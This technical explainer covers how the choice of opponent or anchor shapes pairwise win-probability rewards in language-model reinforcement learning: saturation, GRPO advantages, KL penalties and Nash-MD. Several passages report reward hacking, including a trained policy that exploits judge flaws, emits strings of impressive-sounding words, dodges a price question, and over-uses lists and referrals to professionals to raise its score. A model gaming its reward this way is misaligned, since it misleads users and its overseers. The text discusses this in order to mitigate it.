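# Choosing the opponent when pairwise win probabilities are used as reinforcement-learning rewards

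## How a comparison becomes a reward, and what the opponent decides

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a separate process gives that output a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers use it on language models after first training them on large amounts of text. A program can mark an arithmetic answer right or wrong, but it can't mark a summary or a letter of complaint that way. For such tasks, developers usually collect comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

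The standard method, which Nathan Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores each new answer on its own. Another method compares each new answer with a second answer during training and uses the probability that the new answer wins as the reward. This method requires choosing where the second answer comes from, which scoring answers individually does not.

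The policy, $\pi$, is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The win probability, $P(y \succ y')$, is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to another response, $y'$. The judge is either a preference model trained on comparisons or a language model prompted to compare responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret the win probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer $y$. The response $y'$ is the anchor, and the policy or model that wrote it is the opponent. A fixed anchor stays the same throughout training, while a moving anchor comes from a source that changes as the policy changes. The win rate is the win probability averaged over prompts, responses and anchors.

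Win probabilities are antisymmetric:

$$P(y \succ y') = 1 - P(y' \succ y).$$

A response therefore has a win probability of 1/2 against itself. A policy's win rate against itself is also exactly 1/2, however good or bad the policy is. Both answers come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and the win probabilities for the two orders add up to one.

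Language-model judges are only roughly antisymmetric. A judge that reads two answers in sequence treats the first and second positions differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling the order in the judge's training data reduces this asymmetry but does not eliminate it. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which guarantees antisymmetry but doubles the number of calls.

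### From a win probability to a change in the weights

The policy gradient is the rule that converts rewards into weight changes. For a response $y$ that the policy has just produced, the update is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step: a response that wins with probability 0.8 gets a push of +0.3, and one that wins with probability 0.2 gets −0.3. The 1/2 is a baseline. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy, and Munos and colleagues chose 1/2 because it is what a response scores against itself. The anchor appears only inside the bracket, so whatever an opponent does to training,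 it does through that one number.

Most recipes add a restraint. A judge is most reliable on the sort of text it learned from, and a policy chasing reward can drift a long way from such text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty charges the policy for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

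The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would seldom give; $\tau$ sets its strength. For a reward function that holds still, the best policy has a known form, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\tau\big).$$

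Only differences in reward affect the final policy, and their size matters a great deal. With $\tau = 0.05$, a lead of 0.1 in win probability multiplies one response's odds against another by about 7, and a lead of 0.3 multiplies them by about 400. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that with ordinary reward models, too, a small gap in reward can move a large share of the probability when the penalty is weak. An opponent that widens or narrows the gaps between responses therefore changes the final policy, even if it leaves their order unchanged.

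Many recent systems also rescale rewards within a group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy writes $G$ responses to one prompt, and the bracket in the policy gradient gives way to an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the advantages, so an anchor that lowers every response's win probability by 0.2 has no effect. The advantages reflect the relative spacing of rewards within the group, including any noise in the judge's verdicts. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that noise when the rewards are close together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related bias in tasks with right and wrong answers: prompts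 that nearly all responses get right, or nearly all get wrong, receive inflated advantages. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation for that reason. GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Some users omit the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training models to use tools for mathematics.

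### One reference policy, two jobs

The word "reference" is ambiguous in this literature because the same frozen model can be the target of the KL penalty, the opponent, or both. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues separate these roles by maximizing the win rate against an opponent $\mu$ minus a KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can differ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the same method with anchors drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so one model has both roles. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the reference policy is only the opponent for a system that samples several answers and keeps the best. The notation also varies, since Munos and colleagues write $\mu$ for the KL target.

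A policy is penalized for moving away from its KL target, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and rewarded for beating its opponent. Computing the penalty requires the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns to the policy's text, whereas an opponent only has to supply its own text. A commercial model that returns only text can therefore serve as an opponent but not as a KL target. A developer can also change opponents every hour while keeping the KL target frozen.

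### When all anchors agree on the order

How much the choice of anchor matters depends on the judge's preferences. The simplest assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a score $s$ and

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This requires more than a consistent order. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A must beat C with probability 0.778.

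Munos and colleagues use three answers with scores of log 9, log 2 and 0, which this section calls strong, middling and weak. Each row below gives the three answers' rewards against one anchor.

| Anchor | Strong answer | Middling answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Every row ranks the three answers in the same order because $\sigma$ always rises with the score difference, but the spacing between them depends on the anchor. Against the strong anchor, the gap between the strong and middling answers is about four times the gap between the middling and weak ones; against the weak anchor, it is only 1.4 times as large. Group normalisation does not remove this difference. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the middling one would get an advantage of −0.46 with the strong anchor and −0.14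 with the weak one. With an anchor far worse than all three, its advantage would be about +0.10, so training would encourage an answer that it discourages with the strong or weak anchor, even though the judge is the same.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry preferences, one policy maximises the win rate against every anchor. So if there is no KL penalty and the policy can take any form, the choice of anchor affects the course of training but not the optimal policy. Real training meets neither condition. Munos and colleagues use the same three answers to show why a constraint matters. If the policy must give the weak answer exactly twice as often as the strong one, the highest average score comes from mixing those two, but a policy that always gives the middling answer beats that mixture with probability 50/99. Maximising the average score and maximising the win probability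 can therefore favour different policies, even when the judge fits Bradley–Terry perfectly.

Under this model, the choice of anchor would not matter if the reward were the log-odds of winning, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$. That reward would equal $s(y) - s(y')$, so the anchor's score would only subtract the same constant from every answer's reward. But log-odds have no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that an answer that always wins would earn an infinite reward, and no KL penalty could restrain the policy. Win probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which keeps the penalty effective but also lets the anchor affect the spacing between rewards.

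### When the order depends on the anchor

Preferences are intransitive when they run in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce a circle, so Bradley–Terry rules it out. It can nonetheless arise from perfectly sensible people. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people each have a clear ranking:

- the first prefers C to A to B,
- the second prefers B to C to A,
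- the third prefers A to B to C.

When the judge is picked at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. If A is the anchor, C gets the highest reward (2/3) and B the lowest (1/3). If B is the anchor, A gets the highest and C the lowest. If C is the anchor, B gets the highest and A the lowest. Each anchor produces a different winner, so a developer who picks the anchor also picks, perhaps without noticing, which answer the model will learn to give. Against an opponent that plays all three answers equally often, every answer gets a reward of exactly 1/2, so the reward favors none of them. That even mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

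Xu and colleagues measured how often language-model judges contradict themselves in this way on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. Across four trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions, most often when the three models were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23 per cent. Reinforcement learning often compares answers from one policy and closely related ones, so the upper end of GPT-4-Turbo's range is probably the better guide for a good judge. Both judges are now old, however, and newer ones may do better. Averaged over the whole benchmark, with each pair judged in both orders, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. This is less reassuring for training than for ranking, because training computes rewards one prompt at a time.

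### The opponents to choose from

Language-model training and game-playing research between them have tried opponents of seven broad kinds:

- **One fixed answer** for each prompt, written before training starts.
- **The current policy**, either through a fresh sample or through the other answers in the same batch. Playing against oneself in this way is self-play.
- **A mixture or running average.** Munos and colleagues test a blend of the current policy with the reference policy, and also a model whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights.
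- **Several fixed answers.** *RRC* (2026), short for ranking-based reward construction, bases the reward on how many of a small set of anchors a response beats.
- **The best so far**, which keeps its place until a challenger beats it convincingly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on games played by such a champion.
- **A league**, meaning a stored population of past checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), sometimes with specialised agents among them. AlphaStar used one for the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five drew on its own past versions for Dota 2.
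- **A pool of outside models**, from which a rating system picks opponents of about the policy's own strength.

For any choice of opponent, we can ask whether the learning signal lasts, whether training converges, and whether a higher reward means a better model.

The reward signal weakens through saturation, when nearly every response wins or nearly every response loses and the rewards hardly differ. Benchmarks show that a badly matched anchor can easily cause this. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, using each model in turn as the anchor. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts did little to distinguish the others. Mid-ranked models gave rankings closest to those from a full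 set of pairwise comparisons. An anchor that cannot separate 21 different models on a prompt is unlikely to separate eight samples from a single policy.

Whether training settles depends on whether the opponent changes. A fixed opponent keeps the reward function the same, while a changing opponent alters it as the policy learns. Where preferences are intransitive (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the policy may then cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Some methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a Nash equilibrium. A developer who wants to release the final model needs last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

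With a fixed anchor, rewards from the start and end of training are comparable, though they measure success against only one answer. In self-play the average reward stays at 1/2 whether the model improves rapidly or not at all, so measuring progress requires an outside test. The usual test is a win rate against a single baseline model, but Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the ranking of the models. When they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, the rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

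## One fixed answer per prompt: why the reward saturates

The simplest anchor is a single answer that the developer stores for each prompt before training begins. It may come from the starting model or from a stronger one. The reward function then stays the same throughout training. *RRC* gives this as a reason to expect stable updates, though its own method uses several fixed answers instead of one. As the policy improves, most of its responses eventually beat the fixed answer, and the reward saturates.

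Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat the win rate against a fixed opponent $\mu$ as one of a family of rewards, $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where $y'$ comes from $\mu$ and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is ordinary training on a reward model. If $\Psi$ leaves the win probability unchanged, the method is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The obvious way to carry out IPO is reinforcement learning with the win rate against $\mu$ as the reward, but they thought that could take a lot of compute, so they derived a loss that trains the policy directly on a dataset of past comparisons. More recent systems have used reinforcement learning instead.

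### Two systems that train against a stored answer

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's Pairwise-RL, which takes its anchors from the starting model. That model writes several answers to each prompt, and a conventional reward model picks the best one as the anchor. The judge is a language model that reads the prompt with both answers and gives the probability that one is better. It does this with the answers in both orders, and the reward is the average. Pairwise-RL trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. The critic also reads the anchor, which makes sense because a response's chance of winning depends on the anchor. A version whose critic was not given the anchor did worse on five of six skills.

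On a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Among public benchmarks, it scored higher on instruction following (86.7 against 84.3 on IFEval) and graduate-level questions (55.1 against 52.1 on GPQA), but lower on coding (45.9 against 47.4 on LiveCodeBench). It is hard to tell how much the anchor contributed to these differences, because the two runs also used different judges. The pairwise judge matched human labels on 69.5 per cent of in-house test pairs, compared with 65.8 per cent for the conventional reward model.

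*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used answers from an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as anchors. In its baseline, Pairwise-GRPO, a response earns 1 if the judge prefers it to the GPT-4o answer and 0 otherwise. Training on 7,500 chat prompts raised the average score on five chat and writing benchmarks from 24.3 to 39.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.0 to 67.0 for Qwen-3-8B. With a judge that marked each answer out of ten and no anchor, the averages were 35.8 and 63.0. This is better evidence that a fixed anchor helps, although GPT-4o both wrote the anchors and marked the benchmarks, and may favour answers that resemble its own.

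*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a three-way version for tasks without a checkable answer. A response gets a reward of −1 if it is worse than the stored one, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better.

### How the slope falls as the policy improves

Suppose the judge fits Bradley–Terry and the anchor has score $a$. A response with score $s$ then earns $p = \sigma(s - a)$, and the slope of the reward in the score is

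$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p).$$

The slope has its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, when the response and the anchor are equally good. It falls to 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. A small improvement therefore raises the reward about 25 times less at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$.

For example, three answers with scores of 0, 2 and 4 earn rewards of 0.500, 0.881 and 0.982 against an anchor with a score of 0, so the top two differ by only 0.101. Against an anchor with a score of 2, they earn 0.119, 0.500 and 0.881, and the top two differ by 0.381. In a direct comparison, the judge would pick the better of those two answers 88 per cent of the time. Their rewards are close against the weaker anchor because both answers beat it so easily.

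A similar limit holds without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that, for a model that can succeed, fall back or fail, the policy gradient is at most a constant times $1 - p$ when one outcome is nearly certain, where $p$ is that outcome's probability. The same argument applies to wins and losses.

### The best policy against a fixed opponent

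The slope governs how fast the policy learns. Where it ends up depends on the KL penalty as well. Let $\mu$ be both the reference policy and the opponent, and write $P(y \succ \mu)$ for the win probability of $y$ averaged over answers from $\mu$. With this as the reward, the closed-form solution given earlier becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \mu(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big).$$

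To see why no policy does better, take the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and substitute for $P(y \succ \mu)$. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[P(y \succ \mu)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which the opponent and the reference policy differ. The reference policy still multiplies the exponential, and the opponent affects only the exponent. A single stored answer is the case where the opponent always gives that answer.

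With $\tau = 0.1$ and the anchor at 0, the gap of 0.101 multiplies the top answer's odds over the second by about 2.75. At the same $\tau$, the second anchor's rewards give a factor of about 45. Weakening the KL penalty can't fully make up for a poor anchor. Lowering $\tau$ to about 0.027 would restore the factor of 45 with the anchor at 0, but it would also favour the middling answer over the worst one by more than a million to one.

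Real systems use much weaker penalties than this. Pairwise-RL sets $\tau$ to 0.001, which turns even a gap of 0.101 into a factor of $e^{101}$. The formula would then put practically all the probability on the single best answer, whichever anchor the developer chose, but no training run gets that far. With such weak penalties, the anchor mainly affects how quickly the policy improves on each prompt before the developer stops training.

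### Win-or-lose verdicts in groups of eight

Many judges return only a verdict, so the reward is 1 or 0. In GRPO, this makes the reward saturate more abruptly. *Why2Speak* (2026) explains that when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and each wins independently with probability $p$. All eight win with probability $p^8$, which is 66 per cent at $p = 0.95$ and 92 per cent at $p = 0.99$. At $p = 0.5$, all eight responses earn the same reward in fewer than 1 per cent of groups.

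The groups that still contain a loss have a different problem. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the responses win, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the advantages are

$$A_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat{p}}{\hat{p}}}, \qquad A_{\text{loss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}}.$$

With seven wins and one loss, each win gets +0.38 and the loss gets −2.65. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and changes these figures to +0.35 and −2.47. This version appears in *SPPO* (2026), a paper on sequence-level PPO for long reasoning tasks.

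Even without division by the standard deviation, the lone loss outweighs each win by seven to one, since its advantage is −0.875 and each win's is +0.125. The division changes how much the whole group counts. The total size of the advantages in a group with one loss is 66 per cent of that in an evenly split group with the division, and 44 per cent without it.

Saturation is dangerous when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose every response is better than the anchor, but the judge gets 2 per cent of comparisons wrong. About 15 per cent of groups will then contain a loss. Those losses are all mistakes, and only the groups containing them affect the policy. If the mistakes are random, they cancel out over time and only make training noisier. But judges tend to have consistent biases. If the judge sometimes rejects answers for admitting uncertainty, a policy that nearly always beats the anchor would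 learn little except to stop admitting it.

A developer can skip uniform groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full. This restores the size of the update but requires more sampling, since finding one usable group takes about three groups at $p = 0.95$ and about thirteen at $p = 0.99$. It also doesn't correct the mistakes, and in the example above, it would fill the whole batch with groups that contain a mistake.

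Using the judge's win probability as the reward instead of its verdict avoids exact ties. But after group normalisation, a group with four rewards of 0.990 and four of 0.992 moves the policy as much as a group with four of 0.3 and four of 0.7.

### An anchor too strong to beat

Because $p(1-p)$ is symmetric, an anchor that nearly always wins flattens the reward as much as one that nearly always loses. At $p = 0.05$, 66 per cent of groups of eight are all losses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no successful response gives no gradient under GRPO or three related methods. An anchor that is too strong is arguably worse than one that is too weak, because the policy has most to learn on the prompts it always loses.

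Using the best of several samples as the anchor can bring it close to this point. If the judge always preferred the better answer, a fresh sample from the same model would beat the best of $n$ earlier samples with probability $1/(n + 1)$, which is 17 per cent for $n = 5$ and 3 per cent for $n = 30$. Real judges are less decisive, so the starting win rate is higher.

Huang and colleagues designed their main method, GOLF, partly to get a learning signal from all-loss groups. When none of the policy's responses beats the GPT-4o answer, the policy receives its failed attempts with the judge's criticisms and writes a new set. If any rewrite wins, a winning one replaces a failed response, so the policy has a success to learn from. Training also rewards the policy for rewriting well. With GOLF, Llama's average rose from Pairwise-GRPO's 39.9 to 50.2, while Qwen's rose only from 67.0 to 69.3. This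 difference would be expected if Llama, the weaker model, lost more whole groups to GPT-4o. The details of the rewriting seem to matter too, because Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also rewrites answers from criticisms, averaged only 40.9 with Llama and 67.0 with Qwen.

### Bending the reward curve

Another remedy is to transform the win probability before using it as the reward, usually by taking its logarithm or its log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the slopes of these rewards with respect to the response's score are as follows.

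| Win probability | Slope of $p$: $p(1-p)$ | Slope of $\log p$: $1-p$ | Slope of log-odds: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

Taking the logarithm of the win probability fixes the problem of an anchor that is too strong, but does almost nothing when the anchor is too weak. Log-odds have the same slope everywhere, but they bring back the infinite reward for an answer that always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how easily this happens with small samples, because an answer whose true win probability is 0.8 may well win every comparison when only a few are recorded.

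*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the logarithm from a goal for training. A response counts as good if it would beat a reference answer, and the trained model should give the responses that the starting model would give, conditional on their being good. This multiplies each response's original probability by a power of its win probability, and the exponent sets the strength of training. The reward that produces this result is $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are a reward model's scores for the response and the reference answer.

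In their example, two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With a KL weight of 1, a log-odds reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10, while a log-probability reward multiplies them by about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

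They then trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and the harmlessness reference was a canned refusal. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score, whether judged by a prompted PaLM 2 model or by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed reward also made the policy less prone to answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits it had learned because they raised its reward-model score.

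The reference had to suit the prompt. With a reference of zero for every prompt, the logarithm did worse than the raw score. A reference that is too low flattens the reward while the answers are still poor, and one that is too high leaves the curve almost straight, so the transformation has almost no effect.

Zhang and Ranganath compared the win probability, its logarithm and its log-odds as rewards, drawing anchors from the starting model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with three kinds of judge and four KL penalty weights, and no reward was consistently best. On one dataset, with the most accurate judge and the three smallest weights, the plain win probability produced win rates of 65 to 68 per cent and the logarithm 35 to 53 per cent. On the other dataset, with the same kind of judge and the smallest weight, the logarithm did better. A run's final training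 loss predicted its win rate better than the form of its reward did. These results give little reason to expect that a transformation alone will fix a run with a poor anchor.

### Saturation as protection

Xu, Zuo and colleagues regard the flattening as an advantage. Once the policy comfortably beats the anchor on a prompt, the reward there is flat, so the updates shift towards prompts where the two are still close. A policy that keeps pursuing higher reward on prompts it already wins is likely to start exploiting flaws in the judge, which is called reward hacking.

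*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this more cleanly by changing the reward curve while keeping the same reward model. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), sets the reward to $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over ten samples from the starting model. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the win probability against a fixed opponent. A single sample worked about as well as ten.

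They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Raw score, clipped to a running range | 0.0 |
| Logarithm, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6 |
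| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR (win probability) | 70.8 |

The raw-score policy had collapsed. Its answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's, and some were strings of impressive-sounding words. In a similar run on other data, a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared, and the model praised the beaches without comparing prices. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, which makes PPO unstable. That may also explain why the logarithm, which has no lower limit, did worse than PAR.

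They also found that the win probabilities implied by the reward model tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts only up to about 0.8. Above that, a higher reward did not reliably mean a better answer. This is probably the best argument for saturation, because the reward model is least reliable where the curve flattens. But the curve flattens rather late, so saturation slows over-optimisation without removing the incentive for it. At $p = 0.8$ the slope is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its maximum, and there is another 0.2 of reward to gain. With their KL weight of 0.005, the optimal policy in the closed-form solution would gain nearly all of it.

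The rest of their results fit this reading. PAR's win rate held up through a second pass over the data, while the win rate with the rescaled raw score declined. But they concede that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is a longer period in which a developer can stop training and still have a good model.

Under GRPO, PAR made less difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent during training, while PAR's ended near 62. On Qwen3-4B, the raw-score policy finished slightly ahead, at 84 per cent to PAR's 81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic.

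Group normalisation offers another explanation. If three responses score 3, 3.5 and 4 points above the anchor, normalising their raw scores gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The sigmoid converts those scores to win probabilities of 0.953, 0.971 and 0.982, which are much closer together, but normalisation widens the gaps again, giving advantages of −1.31, +0.19 and +1.12. It is therefore probably better not to divide by the standard deviation when relying on saturation to restrain a policy.

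### How strong the stored answer should be

An anchor somewhat better than the starting model seems like the natural choice, because the policy loses to it at first and then improves through the steep middle of the curve. Xu, Zuo and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by changing how they picked the anchor from the starting model's samples.

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
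| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| One sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

They attribute the decline after 30 to the reward model that picks the anchors, because its highest scores are its least reliable. The more samples it chooses from, the more often it picks an answer it has scored too high. But the drop is only half a point and could be noise.

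Surprisingly, the worst of five samples made a better anchor than a single sample. The paper's explanation is that the worst of five is more consistently mediocre. A single sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so a win probability of 0.7 means something different each time. Consistency across prompts should matter less in GRPO, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

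Making the anchor much too strong also causes problems. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper curve shifted three points to the right, which is roughly what a developer would get from an anchor that the starting model almost never beats. Win rates rose slowly at first, and reward hacking followed once the policy had climbed the steep part of the curve.

Chen and colleagues prove a related result for IPO. They assume that preferences fit Bradley–Terry and that a few good answers are clearly separated from each other and much better than the many bad ones. Under these assumptions, moving the opponent towards better answers always widens the gaps between the good answers in the trained policy. The policy discriminates better, but its responses become less varied.

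They also prove that no fixed opponent is safe for every set of preferences. Suppose the fixed opponent is A, C beats both A and B with probability 0.51, and B beats A with probability 0.9. Training favours B even though C beats both alternatives, because B's reward against A is 0.9 and C's is only 0.51.

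## Google DeepMind's summarisation experiment: fixed, current and mixed opponents

If no fixed opponent is safe for every set of preferences, a developer can let the opponent improve along with the policy. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released one of the first direct comparisons of fixed and improving opponents in language-model training. They trained a summarisation model against its starting version, its current version and mixtures of the two.

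### A game with a KL penalty

They treat training as a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Each tries to win comparisons and pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the other player's penalty, which counts in $\pi$'s favour and keeps the game symmetric. If the opponent never changes, that term is a constant, and $\pi$'s best reply is the closed-form optimum from the previous section. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

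$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

Since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, a developer has to search for it step by step. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one such policy exists. Without the penalty there can be many. For example, if two answers tie with each other and always beat everything else, any split of probability between them is an equilibrium. With the penalty, the only equilibrium splits probability between them in the same ratio as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

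### Nash-MD step by step

Their algorithm for finding the equilibrium is Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that update a probability distribution by multiplying its entries and rescaling them. With a learning rate $\eta_t$, step $t$ works as follows.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to get the opponent: $\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$.
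2. Find each answer's win probability against that mixture, $P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})$.
3. Starting from the mixture, raise the probability of answers that win more: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta_t P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\big)$.

The mixture is geometric, meaning it averages log-probabilities. Suppose there are only two answers, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the reference policy gives it 0.1. If the reference policy has a weight of 0.125, the geometric mixture gives the first answer a probability of 0.84. Picking one of the two policies at random with the same weights would give 0.80.

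Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium. It does so because the equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 in the penalised game against any opponent, including the mixture, while the mixture scores exactly 1/2 against itself. On average, then, the win probabilities never push the policy away from the equilibrium. The second term is the error from taking a step of finite size. If the learning rate falls as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the two terms combine to give

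$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

This is last-iterate convergence at a rate of $O(1/T)$.

The proof assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every answer separately and knows each answer's exact win probability against the whole mixture. It also requires the reference policy's weight in the opponent to be $2/(t+2)$, so the opponent is the pure reference policy at the first step, has a reference weight of 0.125 by $t = 14$, and is almost exactly the current policy after a few thousand steps. With a constant learning rate, the guarantee stops improving at $2\eta/\tau$ because the error term never reaches zero. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, saw this in small simulated games, where Nash-MD approached the equilibrium quickly and then stalled some distance away.

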